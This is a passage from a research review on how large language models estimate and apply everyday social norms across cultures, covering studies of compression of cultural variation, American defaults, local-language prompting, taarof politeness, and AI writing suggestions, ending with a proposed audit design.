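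The comparison was not quite fair, because the participants gave their own ratings while the models predicted an average. Someone who didn't mind singing on a bus, but knew that others did, would have counted as inaccurate. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), asked 320 people to estimate the averages too, and the six models it tested still clearly outperformed the average person.

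Combining people's estimates canceled out many of their mistakes because people erred in different ways. Models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first. In the earlier study, three of the four models greatly underestimated how appropriate participants considered reading in church. Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private distraction from the service.

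### Two ways to get cultural differences wrong

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, extended the test to the 90 societies in the survey of everyday norms. They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the name of a society and one of the survey's 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party. Each model estimated the average rating that people there would give it, on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked every question five times and averaged the answers.

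They used two main measures. The first, compression, compares how widely the estimates and the survey averages spread across societies:

compression = standard deviation of the model's estimates / standard deviation of the survey averages

A value of 1 means that the model's estimates differ between societies as much as the survey averages do, and a value of 0.5 means that they differ half as much. The second measure is the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, which shows how well the estimates identify which societies are more accepting. The researchers calculated both measures for each scenario and averaged them over all 150.

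A model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the first row of this table shows how people in four countries rated arguing at work, and two imaginary models estimated those ratings.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | -1.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Model 1 | -0.6 | -0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Model 2 | -0.5 | 1.5 | -1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

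Model 1 ranks the countries in the correct order but understates the differences between them. A user moving from D to A would learn that arguing is less welcome there, but not how much less. Model 2 gets the overall amount of variation between countries right but misjudges which countries are more accepting. It would warn a user against arguing in country C, where people mildly accept it.

The real models did badly on both measures. The table also gives two results for accuracy within a society, averaged over the 90 societies.

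| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The correlations within a society are high because ratings depend so much on the situation. A model could score well in almost any country by predicting only that people laugh at parties and keep quiet at funerals. To do well across societies, it would have to predict whether people mind laughter at a funeral more in Ghana than in Greece.

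Some of the shortfall comes from noise, since the typical survey average is based on only 54 ratings. Correcting for this noise raised compression to between 0.47 and 0.54. A similar correction that also accounted for inconsistency in the models' answers raised the correlations across societies to between 0.26 and 0.40.

The models understated the difference between countries, but not simply because they avoided extreme ratings. Within a society, their ratings spread 33 to 58 percent more widely than people's did, exaggerating the difference between good and bad behavior.

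The survey's reliance on students does not seem to explain the weak correlations. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with students' ratings, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The survey's country averages also matched those of nationally representative surveys fairly well on belief in God and two other sets of values.

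In the earlier study, GPT-5 did better than 99 percent of Americans. In the 90 societies, its estimates were closer to the local averages than those of 55 percent of respondents on average, ranging from 5 to 94 percent across societies. The difference between the two results is large, though the studies used different scenarios and scales. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, but only GPT-5 reasoned before answering. Models released since then may do better.

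Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found similar compression when two small open models answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey as if they were particular respondents in 30 countries. When each respondent's description gave only age and gender, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation to 0.52, but the simulated averages were only about a fifth as spread out as the real ones. Estimating each country's average from its neighbors' survey results ranked the countries about as well as the models did and came much closer to the actual values.

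Wang also found that the models often ranked countries in reverse order when the prompt did not say what each end of the scale meant. Eriksson and colleagues labeled both ends, so missing labels don't explain their weak correlations.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) is compatible with these findings, even though it reports that models exaggerate how far a person's country determines their answers. It measured how much of the variation among individuals their country accounts for, and that share can be too high even when country averages are too close together. Suppose country averages have a standard deviation of 1, and answers within each country have a standard deviation of 3. Country then accounts for 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent, of the total variance. If both standard deviations are 0.5 in a model's answers, country accounts for half the variance, although the averages are only half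 as far apart as they should be. An assistant with both faults would underestimate the differences between Japan and Brazil, and even more so the differences among Japanese users.

### Kissing, arguing and bargaining

The models recognized cultural differences much better for some behaviors than for others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.07 for talking. The other three models did well and badly on largely the same behaviors.

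The models tended to do best on behaviors that survey participants considered vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues noticed this in GPT-5's answers and publicly registered a prediction that it would hold for the other three models. It did, even after they adjusted for how much societies disagree about each scenario. They suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar conduct. For example, travel guides warn tourists about kissing in public, but few texts compare how people in different countries feel about reading a newspaper on a bus. With only 15 behaviors, it is hard to rule out that the pattern is due to something else kissing, flirting and cursing have in common.

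None of the 15 behaviors is a direct test of assertiveness, self-promotion or strategic dealing. Arguing and bargaining come closest, and GPT-5's correlations for them were only 0.16 and 0.12. These results give reason to doubt that models know the norms for the milder conduct users ask assistants about, but they don't measure that knowledge. For example, participants rated whether it was appropriate to bargain in a restaurant or a job interview, not whether the person bargaining could invent a rival offer. If explicit discussion of a norm does help models learn it, they may do better on modesty than on arguing, because business guides often mention East Asian modesty, though they may also have learned a stereotype from those guides.

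### Richer and poorer societies

All four models made smaller errors about more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues removed each society's average difference between model and survey, so that a model would not be penalized merely for being too strict about everything. Across 85 societies, the remaining error correlated at between -0.52 and -0.77 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy.

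Two features of the survey results account for most of this pattern, which could otherwise suggest that models know rich countries better. Norms in developed societies were closer to the average of the other societies, so a model that guessed the average everywhere would be more accurate there. People in developed societies also distinguished more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios. Since the models drew sharp distinctions for every society, their estimates would fit developed societies better even without special knowledge of them. When the researchers adjusted for both features, development had only a small association with error in GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no reliable one in the other two models.

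The adjustment may remove too much, because development and sharp distinctions are so closely correlated (0.71) that the analysis cannot fully separate them. People in some societies may also have drawn sharper distinctions because their norms are clearer, or just because they answered more carefully. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that the share of participants who passed an attention check varied widely between societies. Careless answers would pull a society's averages toward the middle.

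Another result counts against a general Western advantage. When people in a Western society rated a scenario one point more acceptable than the average society did, GPT-5 raised its estimate by only about 0.25 points. It adjusted by the same amount for African societies and by 0.38 points for Asian ones. All four models adjusted most per point for Asian societies, although the differences between regions were uncertain.

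The evidence of regional bias is stronger for moral values. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) had GPT models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer questions about values such as care, loyalty and purity. The models tended to overestimate moral concern in countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimate it in others, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tested, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are older than the four that Eriksson and colleagues tested.

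A model's knowledge of a society can also be out of date. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate norms for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with the changes between two surveys. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65 percent of scenarios. The other models did so for between 46 and 52 percent, less than the 56 percent they would have scored by always guessing that people had become more permissive.

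### Asking in the local language

The main tests were in English, and a model's answers might reflect some knowledge of Turkish manners only when it is prompted in Turkish. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 scenarios in the local languages of 16 societies. The average correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimates spread further apart. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates differed far more between societies than before (compression improved from 0.41 to 0.82), but matched the real pattern hardly any better (the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.29).

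Language may also change how a model uses the rating scale. If a model gives more extreme ratings in Turkish, for example, Turkey will look distinctive regardless of what Turks think. The researchers checked for this by asking models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Two of the four models estimated the differences between countries somewhat more accurately when asked in each country's own language instead of English, but the other two did not.

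The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia was particularly well controlled, because participants in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models captured how the two countries differed, in either English or Arabic.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests cultural sensitivity, reports almost identical average scores for English and local-language prompts across seven countries. Scores were slightly higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and slightly higher in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. An assistant prompted in Korean therefore won't necessarily show better knowledge of Korean norms than one prompted in English.

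### Which society models assume

Users often don't name a country. To find out which norms models apply by default, Eriksson and colleagues had each model rate the 150 scenarios with no society specified. They compared this default profile with the model's own estimates for each of the 90 societies. The distance between two profiles is the average size of the differences between their ratings.

| Model | Its closest society estimate | Distance to that estimate | Distance to the average of its 90 estimates |
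|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Australia | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.11 | 0.23 |

In Claude Opus 4.6, the United States came second, at 0.17. Among each model's 90 estimates, the American one ranked only between 40th and 81st in closeness to the average of the others, so the match did not come from the American estimate being typical.

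The researchers then compared the default profiles with the ratings people had actually given. American ratings ranked between 4th and 24th closest to the default, depending on the model.

The models thus answered roughly as if an unspecified person were American, but their picture of American norms was so inaccurate that the real norms did not stand out as a match for their answers. This supports the resemblance claim if it means that models treat the United States as the default country, but gives much less support if it means that they hold American norms. A user in Lagos who names no country gets something close to the model's idea of American judgments, which may not fit the actual norms in either Lagos or Chicago.

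Models can predict American ratings well and still match another society's ratings more closely. Predicting American ratings well mainly requires knowing which behavior suits which situation. But a model can single out American norms from 90 broadly similar profiles only if its errors are smaller than the differences between societies. The models' estimates for a named society missed its ratings by 0.7 to 0.9 points on average, several times the distance between their default ratings and their estimates for the United States.

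The rankings are not strong evidence against an American lean, either. Even 24th out of 90 is well above the middle. The distances also reflect overall strictness, and the models generally rated conduct as less acceptable than people did. This probably brought their defaults closer to stricter societies, so the United States might rank higher if the comparison removed differences in strictness.

Other studies of defaults give mixed results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, five of eight models were closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. The United States was the only mainly English-speaking country of the six in the study, so the study could not distinguish an American default from a broader English-speaking one. When the prompt told the models to answer as people in France would, all eight were still closer to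 the American results than to the French ones.

*Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared what models wrote about abstract ideas when the prompt named a culture and when it didn't. Without a named culture, what they wrote about time was closer to the American version than to the Indian or Brazilian one, but what they wrote about success was closer to the Japanese version than to the American one. The culture that a model's default most resembles may therefore depend on the subject, so findings about everyday manners may not apply to other subjects.

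### When the prompt contradicts what a model knows

Even a model that knows a local norm may not use it. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Culture Within* with CultureLens, 9,261 scenarios based on profiles of 75 countries. In one, a colleague in Thailand presents a plan with several errors, and the model must say how to give feedback. According to the country profile, people in Thailand generally avoid direct criticism, so the expected advice is to point out the errors indirectly. This scenario is much closer to assertiveness than anything in the 90-society survey.

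Three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B) picked the expected answer 76 to 87 percent of the time when they were told the country and given two choices. When they wrote their own advice, it matched the country's norm only 58 to 75 percent of the time. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate how well a model will advise someone.

When the prompt did not name the country, the models' advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country narrowed the gap to between 7 and 9 points. This is further evidence that models default to the norms of English-speaking countries, and it shows that naming the country can correct much of this bias.

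Arif and colleagues then added a false statement to the prompt, such as "People generally give direct criticism to others." The share of written advice that matched the real norm fell to 18 percent for Llama, 16 percent for Gemma and 43 percent for Qwen. Llama and Gemma stayed correct in only about a quarter of the scenarios they had got right when the prompt named only the country, and Qwen in about half.

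The models still had the correct knowledge. Blocking the false statement's influence inside Llama and Gemma restored the right answer in 86 to 89 percent of the cases where the model had known it. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the prompt presented the statement. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, all three models gave the right advice less than 8 percent of the time. When the user expressed doubt about it, the figure rose to 43 percent for Llama, 60 percent for Gemma and 91 percent for Qwen. An assistant that looks up local customs on an unreliable website could therefore give worse advice than one that relies on its training.

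Following the prompt is sometimes right. A user may know that people in her Bangkok office criticize one another openly, and a profile of Thailand is a poor reason to overrule her. The false statements in CultureLens were mostly about what people in a country generally do, which a user is less likely to know. Arif and colleagues caution that larger models may resist such statements more often.

They tried to correct the problem with further training. Teaching the models the right answers for each country improved their advice when the prompt contained no false statement, but made them more likely to accept one. When they added examples that corrected false statements, the models gave the right answer to 85 to 93 percent of prompts containing one, even for countries left out of the training. But the models became 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to give the right advice when the prompt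 stated a true norm, and less likely to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario, such as a Thai colleague who asks for blunt feedback.

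## What models advise and write for users in different countries

The tests of advice for 75 countries showed that an assistant may know a local norm and still not act on it. Researchers have also examined how models respond to a user's personal problem, play a part in a conversation, and suggest words to someone who is writing. Models change their advice when they learn the user's country, but it is often hard to tell whether the change suits people there. Only the research on writing measured an effect on users.

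### When a user disagrees with the local norm

A user may know the local norm and not want to follow it. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested how models handle this conflict, using a set of scenarios called PACT. They took norms from two existing collections, which cover 75 and 149 countries, and had GPT-4o write a plausible personal preference that conflicted with each norm. In India, for instance, guests often wait for the host to start eating, but a hungry guest might prefer to eat while the food is hot. The model had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

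Each scenario involves a person who acts and a second person, whose country determines the norm. The researchers also varied which of them wanted to ignore the norm. In one version of the meal scenario, only the guest wants to start early. In another, only the host wants this, and in a third, both do.

Mistral-7B almost always chose the norm over personal preferences, even when both people preferred to ignore it. DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-3-4B usually chose the norm too, OLMo-2-7B was in between, and Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. The models allowed preferences about identity, health or frank communication more often than those based on habit or convenience. A user who says she values directness may therefore get more support for speaking her mind than one who says she is in a hurry.

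Borah and colleagues also compared the open models with versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. This training made Llama much more likely to allow personal preferences and Qwen slightly more likely. It made the other models, especially Mistral, more likely to follow the norm. These mixed results suggest that such training does not always make models more individualist.

The country in the scenario shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for age and 0.7 for gender. Models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings and followed the norm more often in most of Asia and the Middle East. They were stricter when both people came from the same country than when the person acting was a foreigner.

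A model that followed this pattern would give a woman in Seoul less support for ignoring a custom than it would give a woman in Chicago. This doesn't fit the simplest complaint about Western norms, that a model treats everyone like an American. The difference could be a sensible adjustment if people in Seoul enforce the custom more strictly, or a stereotype if they don't. We can't tell which from the scenarios alone.

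The researchers therefore put 63 scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do and what people would consider socially appropriate. The country in the scenario was the strongest predictor of their answers, as it was for the models. Brazilians and Indians were somewhat more willing to follow a personal preference than they thought was appropriate, while Americans and South Africans were slightly less willing.

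Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more exceptions to the norms of a culture they know, and judge unfamiliar cultures by simpler ideas. If so, agreement among outsiders is weak evidence that a norm is firm. This is also a problem for PACT, which assigns one norm to each scenario and takes many of its norms from Wikipedia.

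When models answered the same questions as the participants, their ranking changed. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini, which had allowed preferences most often in the main test, chose the norm more often than people did. Mistral, the strictest model in the main test, was among the closest to people's overall rate. A label such as "norm-following" may therefore describe how a model responds to one kind of question rather than a stable tendency.

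None of the models was good at recognizing which scenarios divided people. The researchers had each model answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, and checked whether its answers varied most where people disagreed most. The highest correlation was 0.24. The study is limited because most of the models are small, all the prompts were in English, and a choice between two options leaves out compromises, such as asking the host whether it is all right to start.

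### One recommendation where people are divided

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) examined how often models side with the majority of human raters, and what the models do when there is no majority. The study covers assertiveness, empathy, emotion regulation and impulsiveness, but not self-promotion or bargaining. The researchers turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action, and had ten people choose the better one for each request. The 550 raters came mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, so the study shows how well models match opinion in those countries.

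Each of 25 models answered every request 20 times. The researchers told the models to recommend exactly one of the two actions in no more than two sentences, because the models otherwise tended to say both had merit.

When at least eight of the ten raters agreed on an action, the strongest models usually recommended it too, but some recommended the opposite in 15 to 20 percent of cases. Small models did much worse. In one scenario, a colleague was spreading lies about the user's work in an office that disliked conflict. Eighty percent of raters favored confronting the colleague immediately, but Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go. In another, a manager was as frightened of layoffs as her team. Ninety percent of raters thought she should hide her fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 told her to admit it.

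These mismatches are hard to explain as American or British norms applied too widely, since most of the raters were American or British. The advice to admit fear resembles management writing that praises vulnerability, which may be more common in text than in offices. The study did not trace where the advice came from.

The models were least like people when the raters were evenly split. Even then, a model gave the same recommendation more than 91 percent of the time, on average. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten different models, typically at least 83 percent of the answers agreed, so a user who tried a second assistant would rarely get a different recommendation.

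Pooled ratings could be one cause of this, because training on a slim majority's preference can make a model favor that choice almost every time. Similar training text could have the same effect. The instruction to choose one action makes the models look more one-sided than they would in an ordinary conversation, where they often present both options. But some users do insist on a clear answer, and they would mostly get the same one.

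### Personal dilemmas in ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested how advice changes between countries. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, leave aging parents for a job abroad, or challenge a manager's bad decision. The prompts were in English or a local language, and some ended with a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

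Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with national averages from the World Values Survey and concluded that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The one clear exception was the dilemma about the manager, where the models' advice was more deferential than local values.

However, the audit's description of what the benchmark measures is wrong. The table compares the audit's description of each survey question with the World Values Survey's 2017–2021 questionnaire.

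| Question | Topic according to the audit | Actual topic | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Religion | Importance of religion in one's life | Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event for work |
| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Moving abroad, reporting a relative |
| 45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
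| 71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
| 75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | A wife's career |

Only question 6 matches its description, so the benchmark is wrong for eight of the ten dilemmas. Catalog entries for the survey's data confirm two of the mismatches. The American entry, World Values Survey (2024), lists question 71 as a question about confidence in the government, and the Chinese entry, World Values Survey (2023), lists question 75 as one about confidence in universities.

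The audit in effect assumed that people who distrust their government would be willing to challenge a manager. The gaps it reported between models' responses and local values are therefore unreliable, including the exception about managers, and so is its finding that models treated Japanese users as more group-oriented than they are.

The scores for the advice do not depend on the survey. Adding the benchmark back to the reported gaps gives an average of about 3.1 (balanced advice) for the dilemma about the manager and about 4.3 (clearly individualist advice) for the dilemma about a newly married woman whose husband wants her to give up her career.

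The wording of the dilemmas may explain much of this difference. The employee says that her colleagues consider open objections disrespectful and that objecting could seriously damage her career, so a cautious answer could simply reflect that warning. The married woman says she does not want to stop working, so a model that supports her may be following her stated wish rather than applying a general belief about women's careers. PACT separates norms from preferences more clearly because it varies who holds the preference.

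The audit is more useful for comparing versions of the same dilemma. The table shows the average score in each of nine countries. Each figure is based on 30 answers, and a higher score means more individualist advice.

| Country | Local language, country not named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
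| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |

Naming the country lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74 when the prompt was in the local language. Scores fell by about half a point for Mexico and China but rose slightly for Brazil and Germany. All the prompts for Nigeria were in English, which makes the comparison particularly simple. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score by 0.4 points.

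The models that scored the answers were given the user's country, so they might have scored the same advice differently for different countries. An accidental check suggests that this effect was small. The Nigerian prompts that named no country had the same wording as a set of English prompts that Jeripity Venkata used for the United States, and the answers scored 4.17 and 4.23 respectively.

These results show that models adjust their advice to a named country, usually by giving more weight to family or community. Without a sound benchmark, the results don't show whether the adjustment was the right size. A Nigerian who wants to leave an unhappy marriage might prefer the advice she would get without mentioning Nigeria.

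### Language and other clues

Many users never name their country, but the language they write in may suggest it. In the audit, the effect of language depended on whether the prompt also named the country. When it did, advice in English and in the local language had nearly the same average score (3.71 and 3.74). In the local language, Claude's advice was about 0.14 points more collectivist, Gemini's was about 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no reliable difference. With only three models and such small effects, the contrast between Claude and Gemini may be due to chance.

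When the prompt did not name the country, advice in Hindi averaged 3.15, compared with about 4.2 for the same dilemmas in English and between 3.90 and 4.10 in the other languages. Jeripity Venkata considers whether formal Hindi could make advice sound more deferential than it is. That can't be the whole explanation, because English advice to users who said they were from India scored just as low. The researcher used machine translation, so awkward or altered wording may also explain some differences between languages.

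Lu, Song and Zhang found a more consistent effect of language when they compared Chinese and English prompts, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE psychological tests and collected 100 answers to each in both languages. In Chinese, both models emphasized relationships and harmony more, and explained behavior more by circumstances than by character. The developer's nationality can't easily explain the difference, since ERNIE comes from a Chinese company and GPT from an American one.

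The language of the prompt also affected practical recommendations. Models were more likely in Chinese than in English to choose an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your future". Telling them in English to answer as a Chinese person had much the same effect as prompting them in Chinese.

That can help a user who wants advice for a Chinese audience, but a user's language doesn't reliably indicate their country. An employee in Singapore may write to her manager in English without sharing American ideas about how to address him. If the assistant assumes an American setting because she writes in English, she has to know to correct it.

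Conversations contain other clues, such as shops, names and telephone numbers. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models use them. In one conversation, a user mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac and later asks about a temperature shown in a picture. The model should infer that she is probably French and answer in Celsius. The tests covered choices of units, including currencies, for users from ten countries.

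When the researchers asked the models to name the user's country, the models were right about 80 percent of the time with one clue and almost always right with two. Yet they still often answered in the wrong units because they did not reliably apply what they could infer about the user. Larger models nearly closed this gap between identifying the country and using the right units when the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering.

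Without clues about the user's nationality, several models most often guessed American when they guessed at all, but they still mostly answered in metric units. This complicates the evidence about default profiles, because a model may follow conventions that don't match the country it assumes the user is from.

Measurement units are a convenient test because each country has an official system. Manners are less clear-cut, and a model can't tell from a local telephone number whether a user shares the local view of boasting or wants to follow it. Telling a model to infer the user's country first could make its advice more relevant to some users and more stereotyped for others.

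### Ritual politeness in Persian

An assistant can also be polite by one society's standards and rude by another's. In Iran, people practice *taarof*, a form of ritual politeness in which they make offers they may not mean, refuse offers they may want, and play down compliments. If a taxi driver says, "Be my guest this time," the offer is a polite formula, and the passenger should insist on paying rather than thank the driver and leave.

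*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) used 450 role-plays to test whether models could do this. About 70 percent called for taarof. In the rest, it would have been out of place. For example, an employee who offers the chief executive a traditional tea might take a refusal as disrespect. The model played one of the people, and GPT-4 judged whether its reply met the expected standard. The researchers took these standards from academic and cultural sources and had native speakers review them. In a check of 50 replies, GPT-4's judgments matched human ones 94 percent of the time.

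They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people. The table shows how often each group responded as expected.

| Group | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as non-Iranians. They had the most trouble making requests and responding to compliments, which call for indirectness or modesty. They did best with gifts, perhaps because people in several other societies also refuse a gift at first.

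An automatic classifier rated about 84 percent of Llama 3's responses as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42 percent met Iranian expectations when taarof was appropriate, so a general measure of politeness would not have revealed the problem. If a user asks for a gracious reply to a compliment, "Thank you, that means a lot" is polite, but an Iranian reader may expect the user to deflect the praise. This resembles the problem of the modest self-appraisal, except that the expected words are part of a ritual both people understand.

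Prompts in Persian helped considerably. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 improved by more than 30 percentage points, and DeepSeek V3 reached 68.6 percent. Removing the mention of Iran from the English prompts made little difference to the larger models. In the survey of everyday norms, local languages improved models' estimates only slightly. The gain from Persian may be larger here because writing a reply in Persian leads a model to reproduce exchanges it has seen in Persian text, while rating behavior on a scale does not. A user who drafts a message in English and then has it translated could lose this advantage.

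All five models are old, and newer ones may do much better. Native speakers missed the expected answer almost one time in five, so Iranians don't agree on every case.

GPT-4o did much better when it only had to describe norms. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) had it write rules of conduct based on the plots of Chinese, Indian, Iranian and American films. People from each country rated its rules as more generic than those written by other people from that country, but about as accurate, or slightly less so for China. Much of the model's accuracy may therefore come from rules that almost everyone accepts, such as not betraying a friend, which don't help a passenger answer an Iranian taxi driver.

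### How suggestions change people's writing

All these results concern what models produce. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether a model changes what people write. The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online, each of whom had lived their whole life in one country, and randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared as gray text of up to ten words whenever the writer paused.

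Each participant wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival or holiday. The fourth, the most relevant to workplace norms, was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The prompt for GPT-4o included the topic but no country.

The suggestions were often worded as if the writer were Western. Common ones included pizza as a favorite food and Christmas as a favorite festival. For the email, the most common suggestions were stock phrases, such as "finds you well". Participants accepted about 12 percent of the suggestions they saw. On average, accepted suggestions made up 53 percent of the text in Indian participants' essays and 42 percent in Americans'.

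Agarwal and colleagues report that Indian participants wrote more like Americans when they had AI writing suggestions. Both their style and their subject matter changed, and some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. Because the researchers assigned the suggestions at random, this is good evidence that the suggestions caused the change.

If two groups accept the same stock phrases, their texts become more alike wherever the phrases come from, so convergence alone would not show that the influence was Western. The suggestions about pizza and Christmas make Western influence clearer in the writing about food and festivals than in the email. An opening such as "I hope this email finds you well" is conventional in many English-speaking offices, including Indian ones, and has little to do with how assertively an employee asks for leave.

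With AI, average writing time fell by 35 percent for Indian participants and 30 percent for Americans, a difference that was not statistically reliable. But each accepted suggestion increased Indians' speed less than Americans', possibly because the suggestions suited Indians less well or because they accepted some that saved little time.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians edited suggestions in 63.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 59.4 percent for Americans. They call the difference significant, but their test treated repeated random samples of the same data as new observations. The spread of those samples suggests that a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

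The participants may not represent most Indian users. They worked on an international platform that mainly serves Western clients, and 85 percent had a university degree. They may have known American conventions better than most Indians do, which could have made them quicker to accept the suggestions. That familiarity could also have made their writing more American to begin with, leaving less room for it to change.

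The experiment measured what people wrote in their essays but didn't measure their beliefs. To show a lasting influence, researchers would have to test whether people later write differently without the suggestions, or judge other people's messages differently.

Some evidence suggests that writing with AI can change people's opinions. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated model moved toward its views. But a model that argues for a position may persuade people more than one that suggests the usual opening for an email. Zhang, one of the researchers who compared Chinese and English prompts, warns that people in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia may absorb individualist values by using AI in English. The researchers examined models' answers and did not test whether this happens.

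Suggestions could also affect norms without first changing the writer's beliefs. A manager sees the emails her employees send but not what they think of them. If most of them accept the same suggestions, she may come to see that style as normal and notice when someone departs from it. In Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm partly because they expect others to, so a change in what everyone writes could eventually change what they think they ought to write. Testing this would require following whole workplaces over time, including the people who receive the messages.

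## How to test whether a model applies one culture's norms

None of the studies described so far asked both a model and people in several societies to judge the same boasts and bluffs. An audit that did so could directly test whether the model's judgments of assertiveness, self-promotion and strategic dealing resemble one culture's. It would need matched messages, enough raters in each country, and a way to check that a rating of 5 means the same thing everywhere.

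### Writing the messages

The audit starts with situations that occur in every country it covers, such as a late payment, an annual self-appraisal or the sale of a used car. If researchers in one country write all the scenarios and translate them, some will make little sense elsewhere. Letting each country's team write its own makes the scenarios feel natural, but then nobody can compare the results. As a compromise, people in every country can propose scenarios, and the researchers can keep those that all the teams recognize.

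Each scenario then needs several versions that differ only in degree.

| Trait | Situation | Mild version | Middle version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | A client is two weeks late with a payment | "Could you look at the invoice when you have time?" | "Please pay the invoice by Friday." | "Pay by Friday or I will stop work." |
| Self-promotion | An employee who led a project writes a self-appraisal | "The team cut costs by 12 percent, and I helped." | "I led the team that cut costs by 12 percent." | "Without me, the team would never have cut costs by 12 percent." |
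| Strategic dealing | A seller would accept $8,000 for a car | "I would take $8,000." | "I am asking $10,000." | "Someone else has offered me $10,000." (There is no other buyer.) |

The facts stay the same within each row because in some of the research on Chinese modesty, the modest answer was also false, so participants who rejected it may have been objecting to the lie rather than to the modesty. The scenario should also specify who receives the message, because people may accept from a friend what they would resent from a stranger. By testing several versions, researchers can find the point at which people in each country stop approving.

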